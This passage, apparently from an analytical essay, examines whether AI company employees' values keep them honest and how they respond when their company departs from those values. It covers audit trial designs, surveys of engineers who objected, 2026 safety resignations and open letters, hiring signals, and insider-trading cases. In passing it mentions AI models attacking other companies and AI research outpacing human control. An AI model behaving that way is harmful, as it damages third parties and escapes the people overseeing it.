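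- **Specific promise and audit.** Testers sign the same statement, and the company checks more of their work.

To measure what people did, outside auditors would compare each team's reports with computer logs of the tests it had run, without knowing which group the team belonged to. They could also plant faults in some models and see whether testers reported them. It would be fair to tell employees in advance that checks would take place, but not when. This warning might make everyone more careful, but it would affect the first three groups equally, so a difference between them would still reflect the reminder or the promise. The difference between the third and fourth groups would show how much additional auditing achieves.

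The trial would have to be large. If 10% of reports were false, the researchers would need about 430 independent reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. But members of a team tend to behave alike. With ten reports per team and a correlation of 0.1 between reports from the same team, the researchers would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many reports. That is about 820 reports from 82 teams in each group, or 328 teams across the four groups, so several companies would probably have to take part.

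Showing reliability would take more data than showing an average improvement. If auditors check n reports and find none false, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of false reports is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one report in 1,000 was false, they would therefore have to check about 3,000 and find none false. The trial should also span several launches, because people who test honestly in a quiet month may not do so just before a deadline.

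The companies would have to let outside researchers publish the results, whatever they were. Otherwise, companies with the most to hide could withdraw or withhold bad results, and the public would hear only from the rest. The experience with banks is discouraging, since 25 of the 27 institutions the researchers approached did not take part in a far less intrusive study.

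## What sincere members do when their company departs from its values

Even an honest test report protects nobody if managers read it and launch the model anyway, and the tester who wrote it must then decide what to do. A sincere member can become a frustrated one without caring any less, because g, what the member stands to lose by acting on a value, has risen. For example, a new manager may dislike objections, or the member may now have a family to support. Other members care but lack the authority to act.

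The economist Albert Hirschman set out the main alternatives in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and readier to speak. An employee of an AI company has roughly five choices:

- **Speak inside the company**, for example to a manager or an ethics committee.
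- **Speak outside it**, to a regulator, a journalist or the public.
- **Stay silent** and carry on.
- **Withhold effort**, by working slowly or badly on the task.
- **Leave**, either quietly or with a public explanation.

An employee who speaks up or leaves on principle remains a sincere member even if nothing changes, because they have acted on the company's values. One who stays silent and keeps working has become a frustrated member. Withholding effort is harder to classify because it usually means deceiving the people in charge of the project.

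### What happened when engineers objected

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviews with 21 of them. The engineers had tried most of these responses, with very different results.

| Response | What the engineer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke inside | Warned that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client didn't care, a manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit |
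| Gave an ultimatum | Told a manager to "write me up or fire me" instead of rushing out a hospital software update | Managers reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| Changed projects | Moved to other work | The original project continued |
| Left | Turned down a contract | The company hired someone else |
| Left | Resigned from a consulting project | The client cancelled the project |

The effect of an ultimatum or resignation depended heavily on how much the employer needed the person. One engineer thought their leaving had probably doomed a project, because nobody else on it could develop software to a serious standard.

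Some engineers withheld effort because they felt powerless. One deliberately wrote a poor program for getting past spam filters, and another "pretended to complete the task but didn't". Sabotaging a spam tool does little harm, but colleagues might rely on a safety test that someone only pretended to run. An auditor who discovered the deception could not easily tell this sincere member from a concealed one.

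It also mattered how much of the company's business an objection called into question. When one engineer reported a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated at once because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Another engineer, at a payday lender, saw no point in objecting to payday lending because that would have meant asking the founders to close the business. At an AI company, a tester who finds a fault in one model is like the crane engineer, while a researcher who thinks nobody should yet be building more powerful models is closer to the engineer at the lender.

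*An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports on three workshops held with 19 participants in the summer of 2021, in which two AI practitioners described similar defeats. One had quit a company that, in this person's view, was building its business on customers not knowing what they were buying. The other spent about six months trying to persuade an employer not to rely on flawed research, and left after concluding that the problem was too embedded in the culture to change. Both thought their employers could have kept them by listening. The workshops did not include the employers, who might have described these disputes differently.

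Employees who object together have more leverage, though they can still fail. Ryan and colleagues compare two protests at Google. In 2018, about 3,000 employees wrote to the chief executive to oppose a contract to develop AI for the Pentagon, and Google halted the work. A similar number protested after the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team who had clashed with the company over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google did not give way, even though some 4,000 other people supported that protest.

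### What stops people from acting

Many of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues said they could not afford to object. One found it easier to act after receiving life insurance money when their father died. Another explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find a new one. At leading AI companies, high pay can make it easier to resign by letting employees build up savings, but harder if they would forfeit shares by leaving early.

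Both hostile and friendly managers discouraged objections. Some engineers found it awkward to challenge a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely had helped because it made the manager's opinion matter less. People can therefore hesitate to bring bad news even in a warm and trusting culture. One employer addressed concerns about military use with a simple policy that nobody had to work on software for it. A rule like this reduces g, because employees can refuse without defying anyone.

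Even people whose job is to raise ethical concerns often lack the authority to act on them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. The interviewees generally found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help, but product managers controlled time and money and prioritized the next launch. One former ethics worker said no vice-president wanted to defend a team that was getting in the way of somebody's product.

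Numerical targets made it even harder for ethics staff to get harms addressed. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than reducing engagement would, and never saw evidence that strong. Ethics staff had no formal power, so they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. The intern's team had three bosses in three months.

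Many of them coped by presenting ethical problems as practical ones. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues steered a project away from facial recognition by arguing that the team was too small to do it. These tactics can work well when the ethical choice is also good for business. They are of little use when someone thinks the company should give up a profitable product, which is when shared values matter most.

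Managers can also defeat an objection by not answering it. For *Social Dynamics of Responsible-Use-of-Data in an Organisation*, Baljević (2025) spent 18 months observing 30 people at an Australian property and construction company and conducted 19 interviews. The company was developing a digital product, and its executives had endorsed principles for using data responsibly. One employee asked two decision-makers for permission to use some data and received "absolutely nothing back". The team also had to complete a checklist of about 100 pages before releasing the product. Only a page or two covered responsible use, and some team members didn't remember seeing those pages.

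In the first round of interviews, employees criticised this neglect but hoped to correct it. By the second round, several said openly that nobody discussed the principles. Baljević had introduced the principles herself and managed some of the people she studied, so she was not a neutral observer. But she could observe events over many months, while most research on this subject relies on what people remember or choose to tell an interviewer. The company was not an AI developer, and its product was much less dangerous than a frontier model, so it may have had less reason to take the principles seriously.

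### How many people would go along?

Surveys give some idea of how many developers would comply with a request they thought wrong. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could help monitor citizens, 74% said they would build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior.

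More developers say they would refuse unethical work when the question is less specific. In an earlier survey, 63% said they would refuse morally questionable work, according to swissmadesoftware's *ethics & technology trends*. The two groups of developers may have differed in other ways, but it is easier to say you would refuse immoral work in general than to say you would refuse a particular feature that a manager wants. Neither survey recorded what people did, and Miklian and Hoelscher's sample was not random.

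If these answers are a fair guide to behaviour, at least one developer will usually object to a harmful feature, but the company may still build it. Suppose that ten developers work on such a feature and each independently has a 26% chance of refusing or escalating. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95%. But on average more than seven of the ten will build the feature, which is probably enough to finish it. The outcome then depends on whether anyone with authority listens to the two or three who objected.

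### From the February resignations to the July letter

Several employees of leading AI companies objected publicly in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter to colleagues. Sharma wrote of having repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, personally and within the organisation, but gave few specifics. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned because the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, Hitzig warned that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to exploit what people confide to the chatbot.

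Other employees tried to change their companies' decisions without leaving. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers not to loosen their limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

Concern grew over the summer. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the world's AI developers pause together, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it.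 The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this process. By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

The open letter barely challenged the signers' employers. The signers addressed the government and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could therefore sign without agreeing on how great the risks were or when to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Both companies welcomed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global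 effort to manage risks* reported. Employees probably risked little by signing a letter that their own leaders had signed.

The letter may still have done some good by reducing pluralistic ignorance. An employee who had worried alone could now see more than 1,300 names. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Employees could also see that the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

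### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

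Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. They would have started to vest in about November, when Anthropic's stock market listing made nearly all its employees millionaires. His departure is unusually good evidence of a high v, because most people who had previously resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however, so it does not prove that he could barely afford to leave.

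Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force the company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered its efforts sincere but did not believe that any company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans unless governments intervened or all developers slowed down together. He was therefore objecting to Anthropic's strategy, much as the engineer at the payday lender objected to payday lending, rather than reporting that the company had broken its own rules.

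People with identical values could disagree about that strategy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careful company keeps racing. If it slows down and its rivals do the same, the chance falls to 5%. If it slows down alone, a less careful rival takes the lead and the chance rises to 25%. When q is the probability that the rivals follow, the risk from slowing down, in per cent, is

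5q + 25(1 − q) = 25 − 20q

Slowing down brings the risk below 20% only if q is greater than 0.25. An employee who thinks q is 0.5 will want to slow down, because the risk would fall to 15%. A colleague who thinks q is 0.1 will want to keep racing, because slowing down would raise the risk to 23%. Both want only to prevent a catastrophe, and caring more about it would not bring them closer to agreement.

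Coxon seems to have thought q was fairly high. He was optimistic about coordination and believed the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable. Executives with a company to run and shares to sell have an incentive to believe that q is low, and their belief may be sincere even if that incentive influenced it. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing on.

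### The colleagues who stayed and the leaders who replied

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior researchers at Anthropic quickly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

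Many others had been saying similar things in private. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon's posts were "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Some formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the effort, asked people to consider whether they should leave and asked those who stayed how they could use their leverage.

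The companies' leaders engaged with the criticism. Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo observed that Amodei still planned to keep building, and concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. That is largely right about the danger, but they may have disagreed about how likely rivals were to slow down too.

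Public promises to slow down if others do could make each company more confident that its rivals would follow, which would raise q. But companies give up little by making such a promise until they have to keep it. The Irish Times also reported that companies feared that agreeing to slow down together would break competition law, and that Chinese developers might overtake them.

Some of OpenAI's policies did change that autumn. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees said they had helped make the company's approach to regulation more cooperative. An OpenAI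 spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the pace of the company's technological progress ultimately drove its policies.

These changes affect how OpenAI deals with legislators, but they don't give a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe any more power to delay it. Curi also reported that OpenAI fired three employees in early October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and took this as a sign that the company had limited tolerance for dissent. OpenAI said the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. If they did leak sensitive information, the company could have had good reason to fire them whatever their views. Either way, colleagues who didn't know the details may have become more cautious about speaking up.

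### Did the values work?

A defender of shared values can point out that employees spoke openly about dangers that their companies had financial reasons to play down. Coxon gave up valuable shares, and Hubinger and Marks contradicted any suggestion that he was exaggerating. The leaders agreed with much of the criticism instead of attacking the critics. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated their models' attacks on other companies, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September after its researchers raised concerns. Employees would have had less reason to raise concerns, and executives to listen to them, in a company that cared only about profit.

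A sceptic can answer that the companies kept doing what Coxon had objected to. On 28 August, 11 days before he resigned, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their leaders promised to slow down only if others did too. Coxon had been unwilling to wait for that, and he was no longer at Anthropic to hold Amodei to the promise.

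The changes that did occur had several possible causes. The companies' models had just broken into real businesses, and politicians in both main American parties were calling for investigations or regulation. Curi's sources said executives were adapting to the political backlash and trying to shape rules they now considered inevitable. The executives might have made many of the same decisions even if none of their staff had complained.

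The researchers were also very hard to replace. Competition for the best had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep them. Curi reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which fits the suggestion that the company's leaders held firm partly because they feared losing staff.

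A comparison with the interview studies suggests that this leverage mattered a great deal. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, and many of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues, also cared about what their companies were doing, but they often failed to change anything, even though they were usually asking for far less than an industry-wide slowdown. The comparison is rough, because the researchers of 2026 also had alarming incidents and worldwide publicity on their side. Still, it suggests that people objected because of their values, and that executives responded because the objectors were hard to replace. If AI takes over more of the research, these employees may become easier to replace, and a company could then ignore them with less risk even if they cared just as much.

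### How departures change who remains

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, even though their complaints would have been the most effective. Their departure can make it easier for the decline to continue. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had started a company's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower with no protection. When he left, the company lost someone likely to discover such a problem.

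This can change a company quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply worried about the risks of AI. In one year, 30% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The company replaces those who left and doubles in size, and 10% of its recruits are deeply worried.

| | Deeply worried | Others | Share deeply worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 200 | 800 | 20% |
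| After the departures | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| After hiring 1,140 recruits | 254 | 1,746 | 13% |

The company now has more worried employees than before, so an open letter might well attract more signatures. But worried employees make up a smaller share of the staff, and a typical team of ten has one instead of two. Someone who counted signatures could think concern was spreading when it was becoming rarer.

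Anthropic does not fit this pattern neatly. If Marks is right, concern is greatest among its most senior people, many of whom have had many chances to leave. Whether people leave may depend less on how dangerous they think AI is than on whether they think joining the race makes it safer. They have a reason to stay while they believe in that strategy and a strong reason to leave if they stop. Over time the company could become more united behind the strategy while remaining just as worried, and its leaders would hear fewer challenges to the assumption that joining the race makes AI safer.

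A departure can also strengthen the people who stay. Coxon's resignation prompted colleagues to speak publicly and gave others an occasion to organise. It probably influenced the industry more than he could have as a new employee who kept his concerns inside the company. But few resignations attract as much attention as his, and a quiet one may have no effect. According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, a safety leader who left OpenAI in 2024.

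### The people who said nothing

Public cases show only the people who spoke up. Even the July letter gives little idea of how many others stayed silent. Not all of its 1,324 signers worked at Anthropic, but even if they had, they would have been only a quarter of the 5,300 people it employed in November. The employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never read it, or agreed and kept quiet.

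The number of public critics cannot settle the matter, because it depends on two unknown quantities:

public critics = employees with a serious concern × share of them who go public

A company with ten public critics might have 20 seriously concerned employees, half of whom went public, or 1,000, of whom only 1% did. In the survey that swissmadesoftware reported, about 53% of participants would raise ethical concerns within their company, and only about 7% would do so in public. If AI researchers behave similarly, most objections never reach outsiders, but this does not mean that most objectors are silent at work.

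Two studies of the subject probably underrepresent the people with the most to lose from speaking. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part would not let the researchers record them. Widder and colleagues looked for engineers who had had ethical concerns, so they could not estimate how common such concerns were.

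An anonymous survey of everyone at a company could do better, especially if it protected people who didn't trust the promise of anonymity. For instance, each employee could toss a coin in private before answering whether they had kept quiet about a serious safety concern in the past year. Those who got heads would answer yes regardless, and those who got tails would answer truthfully, so a yes wouldn't reveal whether that person had kept quiet. If x is the true share of employees who had, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5x. If 60% of a large staff answered yes, the company could therefore estimate that about 20% had kept quiet.

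## Can opportunistic and concealed members be recognised?

Insincere employees are hard to recognise because opportunistic members behave like sincere ones while it benefits them, and concealed members try to look sincere all the time. A coin-toss survey can estimate how many employees kept quiet, but it is designed not to identify them.

### Why professing a value proves little

Anyone who wants a job at an AI company can read its values on the recruiting page and repeat them in the interview. This is as easy for an insincere applicant as for a sincere one, so both will do it, and the interviewer learns almost nothing about whether an applicant is sincere.

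The economist Michael Spence explained what makes a signal informative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers cannot see which applicants are more productive, but they can see how much education each one has. Education need not make anyone more productive. It separates the two groups if productive people find it cheaper to acquire, so that the higher wage justifies the cost for them but not for the others. Similarly, if G is what an applicant gains by getting the job, a signal of sincerity separates people only when

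cost to a sincere applicant ≤ G < cost to an insincere applicant

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company hires only people who have spent two years on poorly paid safety research. Sincere applicants enjoy the work and count the two years as a loss of $50,000, while insincere ones find it tedious and count them as a loss of $200,000. If the job is worth $100,000 more to applicants than their next-best offer, only the sincere ones will do the research. If it is worth $1 million more, both groups will, and the company can no longer tell them apart.

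Robert Frank, also an economist, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a more reliable partner than someone who merely calculates, and that such feelings often show in the face and voice, which people cannot easily control. In an experiment he described, strangers talked for half an hour and then predicted, better than chance, who would cheat in a game for money. This gives some support to interviewers who trust their impressions. But the players stood to gain only small sums, while an applicant to a leading AI company may stand to gain millions of dollars and have weeks to rehearse.

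Managers can learn more from what people do when good conduct requires a sacrifice that is neither too small nor too large. In the earlier example of the compliance condition, the two members behaved differently only when the sacrifice was moderate. A tester who gives up a bonus to report a fault has given some evidence of sincerity. A company that always rewards caution never gets this evidence, and its opportunistic members may go unnoticed until the rewards change.

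### Pay, shares and who applies

Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Candidates can say they would accept this loss without having to bear it. One anonymous candidate claimed to have answered that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified this. If the company rejected people for such an answer, later applicants would soon learn to give a different one.

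Some signals do cost money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares. Fulfilling the pledge will be very expensive, although the remaining 20% could still leave them extremely rich. Anthropic also matches employees' donations, and Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the cost to shareholders. Matching makes giving more attractive to people who care about the cause, but someone who doesn't care still loses every dollar they give. Donations are therefore fairly good evidence that a person cares about something besides money, but weaker evidence that they would report a failed safety test.

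Resigning before one's shares vest, as Jacob Coxon did, is an even stronger signal, but it comes too late to help a company decide whom to hire or trust.

Very high pay makes sincerity harder to judge because it attracts people who would not otherwise apply. The Free Press Journal put Anthropic's base salaries for senior software engineers at $350,000 to $850,000. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that the company also gave shares to administrative staff, and that holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion by the end of September 2026. Suppose 100 people would apply to a company for its mission at any reasonable salary, and a pay rise increases the number of other applicants from 100 to 900. The share who apply for the mission falls from 50% to 10%, even though the same 100 people are still as interested in it.

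When someone joined is a small clue to their motives. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. People who joined in 2021 took a bigger financial risk than these recruits, but some of those early members may have joined because they expected the startup to become valuable.

High pay also deters both opportunistic and concealed members from breaking rules, because they have more to lose if the company catches them. This effect weakens as employees' shares vest, since dismissal would not normally take vested gains away. About $73 billion of the $119 billion in gains had already vested.

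### What an interview can filter out

Even an interviewer who is good at spotting insincerity may barely change the make-up of the staff, because concealed members are probably rare among applicants. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants would become concealed members if hired, and that the interviewer passes 80% of them and 95% of the others. Their share would fall from 2% of applicants to about 1.7% of those who pass.

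| | Concealed | Others | Share concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Pass the interview | 16 | 931 | 1.7% |
| Pass a much better interview, which stops 80% of the concealed | 4 | 931 | 0.4% |

Using the ordinary interview, the company turns away 53 people, only four of whom are concealed. The other 49 miss out on a job for no good reason, and the company goes without the work they would have done.

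Further interviews would reduce the concealed share only slowly. If each round were independent and equally effective, the company would need 18 rounds to bring that share below 0.1%, and would turn away about 60% of the other applicants. Real rounds are not independent, because someone who can fool one interviewer can probably fool the next.

### Small risks across a large staff

A company might reasonably accept a small risk from each person it hires and still face a large risk overall. Suppose that each of 2,000 people independently has a 0.1% chance of committing a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

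The chance of a breach changes little if the risk comes from only a few people. Suppose 34 of the 2,000, or 1.7%, are concealed members, each with a 5.9% chance of a serious breach, and everyone else is perfectly reliable. The chance of at least one breach is then about 87%.

To bring the chance of at least one breach below 5% through better values alone, the company would have to reduce each person's risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 39,000. No interview or questionnaire could show that it had succeeded. Alternatively, it could give only 50 people the means to commit such a breach. The chance of at least one breach would then fall to 4.9%, even with each person's risk still at one in 1,000. This works only if the other 1,950 people cannot get around the restriction, and it may slow down their work.

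Both illustrations assume that people act independently. If people collude or copy one another, breaches cluster. A year without any breach then becomes more likely, but years with breaches have more of them on average.

### Hiding disagreement at work

Many employees who break no rules also hide what they think. In *And the Award for Best Actor Goes to...* (2003), the management scholar Patricia Hewlin described people who pretend to embrace their organisation's values as creating "facades of conformity". In a later study, *Wearing the Cloak* (2009), she found that employees were more likely to create these facades if they felt excluded from decisions or belonged to a minority at work. Those who did so tended to be more emotionally exhausted and readier to leave.

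The economist Timur Kuran described a similar habit in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls it preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people taking a public position consider its effect on the outcome, its effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of expressing themselves honestly. One person's opinion rarely changes what a large group does, so the choice is often between reputation and honesty.

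An engineer who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated may speak gravely about it in meetings at a company that emphasises safety, while a frightened engineer may pretend to be excited at a company that emphasises speed. Neither has necessarily done anything wrong, and the frightened engineer may hold better values than the company does.

Spotting facades would therefore be a poor way to find concealed members. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees exaggerate their enthusiasm, including all 17 of its concealed members. Even a perfect test for exaggeration would flag all 300, about 94% of whom would be harmless.

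The more a company penalises disagreement, the less it learns about its members' views from their agreement, which is one reason to tolerate open critics. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026. The three researchers whom the press identified as those employees had all posted regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. One had written that they were unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Even if the three did mishandle sensitive information, as OpenAI said, that would not show that they had only pretended to care about safety.

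### When trust makes fraud unthinkable

Trust based on shared values makes it easier for people to work together, and it may prevent small groups from developing their own excuses for misconduct. But it can also keep people from even considering that colleagues, especially managers, might commit fraud. If the computer log for a safety test is missing, colleagues who are certain that everyone on the team cares about safety will assume that somebody deleted it by accident, while those who can imagine a false report will ask to see the test run again.

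The danger is greater when top managers promote the culture forcefully and leave little room for discussion, because questioning a colleague then looks like disloyalty. Members can respond by treating trust as a risk they take knowingly, watching for warning signs and being ready to act on them. General cynicism does not help, because people who assume that everyone is corrupt tend to do nothing about it.

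Frank's theory gives another reason to expect some dishonesty to persist in honest groups. Checking whether someone is trustworthy takes effort. When nearly everybody is trustworthy, few people bother to check, so cheats do well and become more common until checking is worthwhile again. If a company's hiring and culture make misconduct rare, its employees may become less likely to notice what remains.

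### Bets on company secrets

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee over activity on prediction markets, sites where people bet on future events. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting a report in Wired, says that Fidji Simo, then the company's chief executive of applications, told staff the employee had used confidential information in connection with such markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reported that the dismissal followed an internal investigation. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades or explain publicly what had prompted the investigation, and outsiders cannot check its finding.

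The evidence that other people did the same is much weaker. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on events at OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025.

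New accounts that place large winning bets just before an announcement are suspicious. But one person can open several accounts, and the bettors could have been friends of employees, staff at other companies or people who guessed well. The 60 flagged accounts therefore do not show how many employees were dishonest, and no public evidence connects any of them to the person OpenAI fired.

In a similar case, US prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. They allege that he looked up confidential data on the year's most-searched people, risked about $2.75 million on the prediction market Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he had certified that he understood Google's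 confidentiality and ethics policies.

His record contained no obvious warning signs either. Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all* reported that Google had promoted him and that he had won awards for his security work. If the allegations are true, he committed a serious breach despite having signed a policy and done good work for years.

People outside Google helped to expose the account. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* reports that online observers began to suspect its owner worked at Google, and that Spagnuolo then allegedly removed its username. Polymarket announced on X that it had flagged the trader, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, and a spokesperson said the company had worked closely with the authorities. The FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments, according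 to Courthouse News' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*. Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies. It also said that the tool he used was available to all employees, so a list of who had access would hardly have narrowed the search.

No court has found Spagnuolo guilty. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the bets were not financial instruments under US law, that the United States had no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes Wired's observation that he was not outright denying that he had made money from internal information. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution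 To Proceed* (2026) reports that in October, in a separate case against a soldier, another judge in the same court left for trial the question of whether such bets are financial instruments.

### The theft of Google's AI files

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone further, to a jury trial. Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains large AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of them.

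In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but overturned those for espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret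 theft* reported.

Prosecutors also said that he never told Google about his roles at two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was promoting his company in China, an intern scanned his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

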